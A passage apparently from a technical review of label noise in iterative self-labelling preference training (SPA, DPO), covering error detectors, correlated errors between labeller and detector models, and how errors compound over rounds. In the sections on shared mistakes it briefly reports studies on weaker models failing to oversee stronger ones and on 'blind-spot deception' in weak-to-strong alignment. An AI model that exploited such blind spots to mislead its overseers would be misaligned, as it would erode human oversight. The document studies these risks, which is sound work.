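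*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) measured difficulty by the gap between the two responses' scores. In samples of 5,000 pairs, those with small gaps also gave worse results under ordinary DPO. But the paper argues that these pairs still carry useful information if training handles them differently. It cites earlier work in which removing difficult pairs made DPO worse on trustworthiness tests. Dropping all difficult pairs removes useful hard examples along with wrong labels and near ties.

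### Low confidence, disagreement and calibration

SPA always flags the least confident 10% of labels, rather than flagging by disagreement. This fixed share limits recall. If 30% of all labels are wrong, even a perfect detector can flag at most a third of the wrong ones. If 2% are wrong, at least four out of five flags are false alarms.

The two rules also flag different labels. In the example with independent errors, the detector disagrees with 38% of labels, so SPA, which flags only 10%, would leave most of the disagreements unflagged. Under SPA's rule, a detector that disagreed with only 4% would still flag 10%, most of them labels it agrees with. SPA's rule has the advantage that the error rate should be higher among the least confident tenth of labels than among all the disagreements, provided that confidence reflects the chance of being right.

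A detector is calibrated if its confidence in labels matches how often they are right, so that 20% of the labels given 20% confidence are right. SPA only needs to rank labels by confidence to pick its 10%, but deciding what to do with a label requires the confidence values themselves. If the detector is calibrated, 20% confidence is a good reason to flip a label, while 90% would match SPA's softened target. One minus the average confidence in the flagged labels would also give the detector's precision without any trusted labels.

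Extrapolation makes calibration harder. In its exact form with $\lambda = 1/2$, it turns a margin of −0.6 into −0.9 and so lowers the confidence from 35% to 29%. It doesn't change how often those labels are right, so at most one of the two models can be calibrated. DPO may also harm calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same data in different ways and found that supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO made calibration worse. That test measured confidence in answers to questions, and DPO margins may behave differently. Even a perfect fit to SPA's training data would calibrate the detector to the labeller's labels, including the wrong ones.

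### Weighting labels by their estimated reliability

Instead of flagging some labels and trusting the rest, a developer can estimate the chance that each label is right. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this with Bayes' rule. Let $\eta$ be the share of the labeller's labels that are right, and $\sigma(m)$ the probability that the model in training gives to the label. The probability that the label is right is then

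$$\rho = \frac{\eta\,\sigma(m)}{\eta\,\sigma(m) + (1-\eta)\,(1-\sigma(m))} = \sigma\!\left(m + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)$$

In the second form, the labeller's reliability is a term added to the margin. With $\eta = 0.7$, a label is more likely wrong than right only when the margin is below −0.85, and with $\eta = 0.9$ only when it is below −2.2. So disagreement alone does not justify flipping a reliable labeller's label. The training loss is $\rho\,\ell(m) + (1-\rho)\,\ell(-m)$, and RE-PO keeps updating $\eta$ towards the average of $\rho$.

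The formula treats the model's judgment and the label as independent evidence. When a calibrated 80% accurate detector agrees with a 70% accurate labeller, it gives $\rho = 90\%$, which matches the first row of the earlier table. If both are wrong on the same 15% of pairs, the true figure is 81%. Cao and colleagues prove that their estimate of $\eta$ converges to the true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated, but they warn that a badly misaligned model could give wrong labels high confidence. In their tests, RE-PO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 28.5% to 35.5%. The 35.5% result came from starting with $\eta = 0.9$, and other starting values gave about 31%.

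Another approach is to learn the weights. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, first derive the weights that would cancel the noise. If the target favors a response with probability $p^*$ and the noisy labels favor it with probability $p^{\text{obs}}$, labels for that response need

$$\frac{p^*/(1-p^*)}{p^{\text{obs}}/(1-p^{\text{obs}})}$$

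times the weight of labels against it. For $p^* = 80\%$ and 30% random flips, $p^{\text{obs}}$ is 62% and the ratio is about 2.5. Nobody knows $p^*$, so a small network learns the weights from the two implicit rewards. Its training favors weights that keep the model's preferences stable when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. On a summarisation dataset with 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for intact labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped, the weights were 0.56 and 0.41, and on Anthropic-HH they were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. The method thus separated labels worst where there were most errors to find. A consistent taste for long answers would probably also pass the stability test, because the translation leaves the answers unchanged.

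Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility, that the pair is a tie. Their method subtracts the running average of recent margins from a pair's margin and divides by the running standard deviation. The result, $z$, determines three weights that sum to one:

$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto k_1 e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto k_2 e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto k_3 e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

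The developer chooses the constants $k$ and $\tau$. The loss is a weighted sum of $\ell(m)$, $\ell(-m)$ and a term that pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO and gradually introduces this loss, mainly for pairs on which one weight is clearly larger than the others.

Because $z$ is relative, the weights can be inconsistent with the model's confidence. If recent margins average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a label with a margin of 0.1 has a $z$ of −0.8. With all constants set to one, its flip weight is 71%, although the model's probability that the label is right is 52%. In a test with 5% of labels deliberately flipped, the average flip weight was 26.5%. Cho, Ahn and Yun therefore call these numbers routing weights and say they are not calibrated probabilities.

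PLC-DPO still does well on benchmarks. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, answers from models trained with PLC-DPO beat those from models trained with ordinary DPO on the same data 60.5% of the time, against 55.5% for the next-best method. RE-PO's win rate was 49.2%, so its gains didn't carry over to this comparison. On two fairly clean datasets, PLC-DPO was about level with DPO, but when 30% of their labels were flipped, it won about 70% of comparisons. One would expect this pattern if the method corrects wrong labels.

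An experiment with a smaller model suggests that flipping labels helps. The full method won an average of 59.0% of comparisons across four benchmarks, compared with 53.4% for a version that only reduced the weight of doubtful labels and 51.6% for one without the flip option. Small differences between versions mean little, because one of the benchmarks has only 80 prompts and its results varied by about seven points between random seeds in a separate test.

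Detection is moderately accurate. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped label had a higher flip weight than an intact one 73% of the time. Because these flips were artificial, the labels carried evidence independent of the model checking them. Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the trained model and its reference share systematic errors, and in SPA the reference model is also the labeller.

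## Mistakes that labeller and detector share

A detector can't catch a labeller's mistake if it makes the same mistake. In SPA, both models come from the same version of Mistral-7B, both learned what a good answer looks like from the same 2,000 seed pairs, and the detector trains on the labeller's labels in every round. They are therefore likely to be wrong about many of the same pairs.

### What a detector inherits

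Some biases go back to pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Gemma tended to favor words about relationships, and models built on Llama words about freedom and achievement. Even when one developer had trained both kinds on the same preference data, the Gemma version scored "Love" highest and the Llama version "Freedom". The pretrained models' word probabilities show the same difference. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, using identical data for both families, more preference data made the difference smaller, but it could persist.

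SPA probably avoids part of this problem. Its labelling score subtracts the initial model's log-probabilities, which cancels any extra probability that pretraining gave to "Freedom". But pretraining also affects which features of a response a model learns to treat as signs of quality from a few thousand pairs, and the subtraction doesn't remove that effect.

Shared preference data can also give models the same shortcuts, even if they come from different families. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, that had all trained on one collection of preference data. In a sample of that data, annotators slightly favoured jargon, choosing the response that contained it in 54.4% of pairs where the other did not. But on test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the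 majority choice of three human judges more than half the time. Across all five features tested, which also included length, flattery and vagueness, the average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

The most direct way for a detector to pick up the labeller's mistakes is by training on the labeller's labels, since the detector tends to learn whatever rule those labels follow, right or wrong.

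### A labeller that rewards a confident tone

Suppose a round contains 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions, and each pair has one confident answer and one hedged answer. The confident answer is more accurate in 700 pairs and the hedged one in 300. The labeller's reward rises with a confident tone, so it labels the confident answer better in 950 pairs. In the other 50, the confident answer contains an error so obvious that the labeller correctly prefers the hedged one.

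| Answer labelled better | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 700 | 250 |
| Hedged | 50 | 0 |

The labels are 75% accurate, and they are largely consistent with one another because 95% of them follow the same rule of favoring confident answers. The next model trains on them and raises the probability of confident wording. By the end of the warm-up, it gives high confidence to the labels that follow the rule and low confidence to the 50 exceptions.

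SPA then flags the least confident 10%. For simplicity, suppose it checks all 1,000 pairs and the model has learned only the rule about tone. SPA flags all 50 exceptions, although their labels are correct. The other 50 flags fall at random among the labels that favour confident answers and catch about 13 of the 250 wrong ones. Recall is 5% and precision is 13%. A detector that picked 100 labels at random would have caught about 25 wrong ones.

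Acting on these flags makes the data worse. Flipping the flagged labels lowers accuracy from 75% to 68%. Dropping the flagged pairs lowers it to 74% and removes every example in which a hedged answer wins. Softening the labels does the least damage, but it weakens the only ones that could have corrected the bias. The detector agrees with about 95% of the labels, which could easily look like a sign of clean data.

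The example is extreme because a real model would also learn other patterns, some of which might reveal the mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out how much two models' errors overlap in practice.

### How similar the mistakes of different models are

Two accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so a measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA:

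$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples one from its predicted probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies as these, but whose errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA lies between −1 and 1, and zero means that the models agree as often as models with independent errors would. A 70% accurate labeller and an 80% accurate detector with independent errors would agree on 62% of preference pairs. If they agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47.

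Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice questions and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in over 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. There, sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 points and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after the analysis accounted for developer and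 architecture. On the first leaderboard, a Llama model that handles images and a closely related text-only one gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

The rates from Kim, Garg and colleagues don't carry over directly to preference labels, where two models that are both wrong always agree. The important quantity for a detector is how often both models are wrong at once, which these rates don't measure.

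Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a test of reward models with known answers. Nine language models from seven families judged each pair. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44, where zero would mean unrelated errors. Judges from the same family had a correlation about 0.11 higher than judges from different ones. A standard formula converts an average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

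$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.44} \approx 2$$

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 92.7% of the time, less often than the best single judge (95.5%). In a separate test on whether one sentence implies another, asking the judges to reason step by step didn't help and raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

More recent models share mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared current language models with Jev, a cheap classifier that scores texts against written criteria. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated these errors, so a stronger checker didn't solve the problem. Some of these "errors" may reflect a different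 standard, since the models scored texts lower than the human raters did on most of the rating scales.

There is also some evidence that a stronger model can avoid its labeller's mistakes. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models with seven to nine billion parameters on labels from models with one to three billion. They looked at test questions that the small model got wrong but that the large model could answer after training on correct labels. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the large model still answered 71.9% of these correctly. Large models also gained more from the labels when their mistakes before this training were less similar to the small model's. But the larger models had knowledge of their own from pretraining, while SPA's detector has the same size and pretraining as its labeller.

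### False agreement and its two causes

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) separates the effects of correlation and accuracy. The study tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on true and false claims from five datasets. The claims covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and the sentiment of film reviews. There were 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models.

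Gorbett and colleagues measured each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. They recorded the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the claim is true. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations. They used two types of probe, mass-mean and logistic.

False agreement is the share of false claims that both models accept. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. Then

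$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. If the weaker model has an error rate of 10% and the better one 5%, the rate of false agreement is 0.5% when their errors are independent. It can be as high as 5% if the weaker model makes every mistake that the better one makes.

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation but did little to reduce false agreement. With mass-mean probes, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because two of the five families had only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in cross-family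 pairs, where they raised the error rates. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families.

The main reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. Changing the model family reduced that half by roughly one percentage point at most, while individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Accuracy made a bigger difference. When Gorbett and colleagues switched from text answers to mass-mean probes, with both set to accept the same number of claims, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The correlation didn't fall (0.25 for text answers and 0.28 for probes), but the probes made fewer errors.

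### What such correlations would do to recall

The same formula gives the share of preference pairs that labeller and detector both get wrong, if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates on those pairs. For the 70% accurate labeller and the 80% accurate detector, with a flag wherever they disagree, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6.0% | 80% | 63% |
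| 0.25 (text answers, Gorbett and colleagues) | 10.6% | 65% | 67% |
| 0.36 (probes within a family, Gorbett and colleagues) | 12.6% | 58% | 70% |
| 0.44 (judges of preference pairs, Kohli) | 14.1% | 53% | 73% |
| 0.76 (highest possible) | 20.0% | 33% | 100% |

So a correlation that looks modest can double the number of shared errors. At a correlation of 0.36, the detector misses 42% of the wrong labels instead of 20%.

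A detector finds more of the wrong labels when its mistakes are less correlated with the labeller's. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises recall from 58% to 64%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and raising the detector's accuracy from 80% to 85% helps about as much, with recall rising to 65%. A developer choosing between two detectors therefore needs to know both the accuracy and the correlation of each, and would do worse by picking a less accurate model just because it comes from a different company.

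Gorbett and colleagues measured both correlations on factual claims, not preferences, and only for errors on false claims. Their models judged fixed claims from existing datasets, and they expect that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, as SPA's detector does. Neither they nor Kohli studied a detector that had trained on its labeller's labels, so the correlation for SPA could well be above 0.44.

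Gorbett and colleagues found that shared training data had little effect on the correlation when the labels were correct. Training the two probes in a pair on separate halves of the labelled claims, instead of on the same claims, lowered the correlation by only 0.04 for logistic probes and not at all for mass-mean ones. With correct labels, shared data could give the probes only accidental patterns in common. SPA's labels contain the labeller's own mistakes, so a detector trained on a separate half of them would still learn the preference for a confident tone.

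### What a consistency check can and cannot see

Measuring false agreement normally requires trusted labels. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect part of it without them, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and we can tell this without knowing which. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens, called the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

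Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the check exposes six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and can't be distinguished from correct answers without labels. Gorbett and colleagues call such cases shared flips and prove that unlabelled verdicts aren't enough to determine how common they are.

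The check worked best on models that tend to say yes to everything. For text answers, it exposed 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, but only 30% to 78% after a correction for this tendency. For mass-mean probes on questions about a passage, it exposed 5%. Because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself, the check exposes the least false agreement when models are most consistent.

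The obvious version of this check for preferences would compare the claims "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". It would be useless for SPA because an implicit reward gives each response a single score, so a model can't rank each of them above the other. Its two probabilities, $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$, add up to one. The consistency floor is therefore zero, and every error that SPA's labeller and detector share is a shared flip. Rewording the responses could expose some contradictions, since implicit rewards often change under paraphrase, but paraphrases that kept a confident tone wouldn't expose a bias towards it.

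A committee of models also misses the errors that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, point out that disagreement among judges can identify ambiguous prompts or one judge's peculiarities, but can't by itself rank the errors that all of them endorse.

SPA's rule uses confidence, so it can catch some shared errors that a rule based on disagreement would miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested a similar idea on claims that both probes accepted, using the confidence of the less certain probe. Among the 10% of claims with the lowest confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. Using confidence should work for errors on difficult or borderline cases, but it fails for an error like the one about tone, where the detector is confident because it has learned the same mistaken rule.

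More accurate probes did better still. Gorbett and colleagues used logistic probes to look for mistakes among the claims that both mass-mean probes had classified as true. Given one false and one true claim from this set, the logistic probes ranked them correctly 90% of the time. This is good evidence that a stronger detector can find errors that weaker ones share, even when it reads the same underlying models. However, the logistic probes became more accurate by training on correct labels, which SPA's detector doesn't have after the seed data.

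### Confident errors where the labeller is unsure

A stronger model can also make new mistakes where the weaker one is only uncertain. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in preference data about harmlessness and helpfulness. They trained a weak model on human preferences, used it to relabel new pairs, and trained a strong model on those labels. Both models then ranked unseen pairs that humans had labelled.

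Their measure is the share of the strong model's errors in which the strong model gives the better response a probability below 25% and the weak model gives that response a probability between 25% and 75%. They call this "blind-spot deception", but the measure only counts confident errors and doesn't test whether the strong model intends to deceive anyone.

The share ranged from 0.2% to 45.7% across eight combinations of dataset and training method. It was highest on one dataset when both models had been trained with reinforcement learning. On the other dataset, the same training methods gave 7.3%, and the highest share, 16.2%, came from a weak model trained on example answers instead. The share tended to be higher when the strong model's confidence varied more, but eight settings, all with Llama models, are too few to establish a general rule.

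An error of this kind can affect a detector in two ways, because the labeller is nearly undecided and its label could go either way. If the label is right, the detector gives it very low confidence and flags it, and a method that flips doubtful labels would make it wrong. If the label is wrong, the detector supports it with high confidence. In its exact form, SPA's extrapolation would make the detector even more confident in such errors.

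### Treating shared bias as a possible explanation

When a detector agrees with a label, the label may be right, or the detector may share the bias that led the labeller to get it wrong. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, built a method that allows for both possibilities when checking labels from people or AI. In their main example, an annotator wrongly prefers the longer of two responses, and two reviewers with the same bias approve the label. A system that treats the approvals as independent evidence may then accept the label.

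JABER estimates the probability of every combination of two unknowns: whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is active. With one possible bias, the probability that a reviewer approves the label is

$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma(\pm w + b)$$

The sign is plus if the label is right and minus if it is wrong. $w$ describes how well the reviewer can tell right labels from wrong ones, and $b$ is the shift caused by the shared bias, or zero if the bias is inactive.

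Suppose $w = 1$ and an active bias gives $b = 2$ in favor of the label. Without the bias, a reviewer approves a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. With the bias, a reviewer approves a wrong label 73% of the time, the same rate as for a right label without the bias. If the label starts with a 70% chance of being right and five reviewers in a row approve it, ordinary updating raises that chance to 99.7%. JABER raises it to 93% if it starts from a 30% chance that the bias is active.

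The difference grows with more reviews. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, ordinary updating converges on certainty that the label is right. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever $b$ is greater than $w$. In this example, JABER's estimate settles at 84% rather than certainty, but JABER still doesn't find the mistake because the reviews can't distinguish the two explanations.

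JABER can then request a new label instead of another review. The new label is useful evidence if its source's sensitivity to the bias, relative to its ability to judge, differs from that of the earlier sources. The method requires estimates of how strongly each bias affects each source, and it covers only biases listed in advance. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, JABER reduced the expected combined loss from checks, wrong labels and unresolved cases by an average of 4.65%, compared with a version that tracked the two unknowns separately.

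SPA doesn't represent shared bias. Its detector treats high confidence as a reason to keep a label, even if that confidence comes from the same preference for a confident tone that produced the label. In JABER's terms, another check by a model with that preference is one more biased review. A new label from a source less affected by tone could show whether the detector is confident because the label is correct or because it shares the preference.

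## How undetected errors carry over from round to round

The model trained in one SPA round writes and labels the answers for the next, so a wrong label that the detector misses affects the next round's data as well as its own training pair. If the label favors a confident tone, the model trained on it will tend to write in that tone more often and favor it more when labeling.

The labelling score makes such a mistake last. Write $\pi_0$ for the model trained on the seed pairs, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the models after rounds 1 and 2. In round 3, SPA scores an answer by

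$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_{\text{init}}} = \beta\log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{\text{init}}} + \beta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + \beta\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}$$

The first term comes from GPT-4's seed labels, and the other two from the model's own labels. SPA never returns to the seed pairs, so a bias learned in round 1 stays in every later score unless a later round happens to undo it.

Repeated training also amplifies the effect of the reward's errors. Each round uses the previous model as its reference, so nothing pulls the model back to the initial one. If the seed training and round 1 both reached the exact solution for the same reward, the result would be $\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{init}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$, the same model as training once from $\pi_{\text{init}}$ with a pull of $\beta/2$. After three rounds, the equivalent pull would be $\beta/4$. Iteration therefore produces a model that is more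 strongly aligned in SPA's sense and increasingly writes the answers that its reward overrates.

### Two kinds of error over several rounds

A small invented example shows what this can do to the labels. Suppose 30% of the first labels are wrong, 20% for reasons the detector can see and 10% for reasons it shares with the labeller. Half of the visible errors disappear in each round. The shared errors either stay constant or grow by a fifth each round:

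| After round | Visible errors | Shared errors, constant | Total | Shared errors, growing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 12% | 22% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 14.4% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 17.3% | 19.8% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 10% | 10.3% | 29.9% | 30.2% |

If the shared errors stay constant, the labels' error rate keeps falling but never drops below 10%. If the shared errors grow, the error rate starts rising in round 3, and after six rounds it is slightly higher than at the start. The rise begins once a fifth of the shared errors exceeds half of the visible errors.

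A developer who watches only the detector's results would miss this. The rate of errors the detector can catch falls from 20% to 2.5% in three rounds, which looks like an eightfold improvement, but the true error rate in the growing case falls by only a third. The detector's best possible recall also drops from 67% to 13%, even though the detector has not changed, because most of the errors it can catch are already gone.

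### Longer answers in every round

Answer length is the clearest candidate for such a growing error in SPA. Kim and colleagues report these averages on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Mistral-7B after | Characters per answer | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 901 | 4.72% | 7.58% |
| DPO on the seed pairs | 1,802 | 7.68% | 9.03% |
| Round 1 | 2,150 | 12.95% | 11.88% |
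| Round 2 | 2,749 | 19.94% | 16.23% |
| Round 3 | not reported | 21.13% | 15.39% |

About half of the growth up to round 2 came from the seed labels, before the model had labelled anything. GPT-4 probably prefers somewhat longer answers, so some of this growth is correct by SPA's own target. But the comparison model trained on all of UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels wrote only 1,552 characters on average. SPA's answers were much longer, although its extra training stages could explain some of the difference.

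The growth is more surprising because SPA cuts off its training answers at 300 tokens, or about 900 characters by Kim and colleagues' estimate, to reduce length bias. After the seed training, the model's typical answer is twice that long, so in many pairs both answers probably reach the limit and have the same length. The labeller may then favor the more detailed opening, which leads to a longer answer once the limit is removed. A detector that compared the lengths of the two training answers would miss this preference.

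SPA's detector was switched on in these runs, and answers still got longer. Kim and colleagues don't report lengths without it, so it may have slowed the growth a little. But a preference for expansive answers is the kind of consistent pattern that the detector learns to treat as correct. The correction is also too weak to stop the growth. SPA softens only about 8% of a round's labels, so even if every flagged label wrongly favored the expansive answer, softening them would remove less than 2% of the round's total training push.

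A direct penalty worked better. Kim and colleagues subtracted an amount proportional to length from each answer's reward before labelling. This shortened answers by 6% in round 1 and 11% in round 2, to 2,448 characters. The round 2 win rate fell from 19.94% to 18.23%, and the length-corrected rate from 16.23% to 14.46%. The uncorrected rate should fall if the judge favours long answers. The fall in the corrected rate suggests that the penalty also reversed some labels that were right, though this 1.8-point fall is smaller than the 2.6-point spread between seed samples. The penalty can reduce the length bias because people already knew to look for it.

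### Whether SPA was still improving in round 3

In the table, SPA's length-corrected win rate falls from 16.23% to 15.39% in round 3, although it improves consistently according to the caption of a figure showing progress by round. The rate falls similarly in versions without the detector, from 15.08% to 14.41%. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues write that they saw improvement only up to round 2.

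The fall may be due to chance. The 16.23% figure comes from one sample of seed data, and the average over three samples after round 2 was 15.46%, almost the same as the result after round 3. So quality corrected for length probably stopped improving after round 2, while the uncorrected win rate rose by another 1.19 points. Average MT-Bench scores, however, rose with further rounds.

There is little evidence from other base models. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, showed no clear gains beyond round 2, and Kim and colleagues report its results from round 1. They stopped training Llama-3 and Phi-3 after two rounds because Mistral hadn't improved beyond round 2, so we don't know at which round those models would have peaked.

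### Errors that survive in the weights

Errors can also accumulate when a model doesn't label its own data. *TPMM-DPO* tested this with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Round 1 used pairs from Anthropic-HH with their human labels. For rounds 2 and 3, the model wrote new answers and an outside reward model labelled them. In every round, the researchers flipped a share of the labels at random. The figures are win rates against the starting model:

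| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The model improved in every round when no labels were flipped, but peaked in round 2 when only 10% were. The flips were random and chosen anew each round, so a biased labeller can't explain the decline. The damage must have carried over through the model, which supplies the next round's starting weights, reference model and answers.

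The proposed remedy replaces the reference model with a weighted average of the weights of all earlier models. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%. But it also raised the win rate without flips from 63.9% to 70.8%, so most of the benefit seems to have little to do with the added noise. With 50% flipped, it hardly helped, which makes sense because labels flipped half the time contain no information about which answer is better.

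Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then trained each generation on its predecessor's output. With ordinary fine-tuning that restarted from the initial model each time, the trait mostly stayed constant or faded. They also used DPO to train models to prefer the latest model's answers to the initial model's. The trait then reliably grew if each round continued from the previous weights, and in some runs it reached an extreme. The growth mostly vanished if each round restarted from the initial model.

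SPA starts each round from the previous round's weights, so it resembles the case in which traits grew. The comparison isn't exact, because in Roe and colleagues' experiment the newer answer was always preferred, whereas SPA's labeller chooses between two answers from the same model. Still, restarting each round from the initial model would be easy to test. It wouldn't correct any labels, but it might prevent a bias from building up in the weights.

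As the two answers in a pair become more similar, they get harder to label, and training can also stall. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds in which a Llama model graded its own answers. The quality gap between the answers labelled better and worse, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. They show that the DPO gradient vanishes as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge.

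Their remedy uses the initial model's lowest-scoring answer as the worse answer in a pair whenever it scores below the current model's lowest-scoring answer. After four rounds, this change alone raised the length-corrected win rate from 19.9% to 25.7%. But it brings the training closer to the setup in which Roe and colleagues saw traits grow. If the initial model writes short answers, as SPA's does, rejecting them could train the current model to avoid short answers. With the full method, which also takes better answers from a temporary future model, answers reached 2,063 characters after two rounds, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

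### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives a more optimistic account, in which repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. As before, the reward of an answer is its log-probability under the current model. The paper measures the quality of a model by its condition number:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the model's most likely answer. A model that gives this answer a probability of 50% on every prompt has a condition number of 2, and one that spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 answers has a condition number of about 1,000. Training fails when the new model gives its most likely answer a probability of 50% or less. In the worst case, a single round of training on $n$ pairs fails at a rate of at least roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, where $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's condition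 number.

Over $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the likeliest answer has a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is bounded, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run assigns to its most likely answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely. The proof assumes that both are positive and that the model can represent the exact solution for its training objective. Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 8,000 pairs and $c = 0.1$, each further round divides it by more than five.

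These values may be realistic for short answers, but not for SPA's longer ones. If the likeliest token has a probability of 90% at each of 300 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. With a $c$ that small, halving the second term would take more than 100,000 rounds. The first term alone makes the bound far larger than one, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A more basic limitation is that "poor" in this theory describes a starting model that is undecided rather than mistaken. Suppose a model is asked where Larry Page took his first degree, and it gives 60% to "Stanford", which is wrong, and 40% to "Michigan", which is correct. Its condition number is 1.7, which counts as a good start. By the earlier derivation with $\beta = 1$, three rounds raise "Stanford" to 96%. The paper presents its result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases,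 but the theorem guarantees only that the model becomes confident, even if its answer is wrong.

### From stalling to collapse

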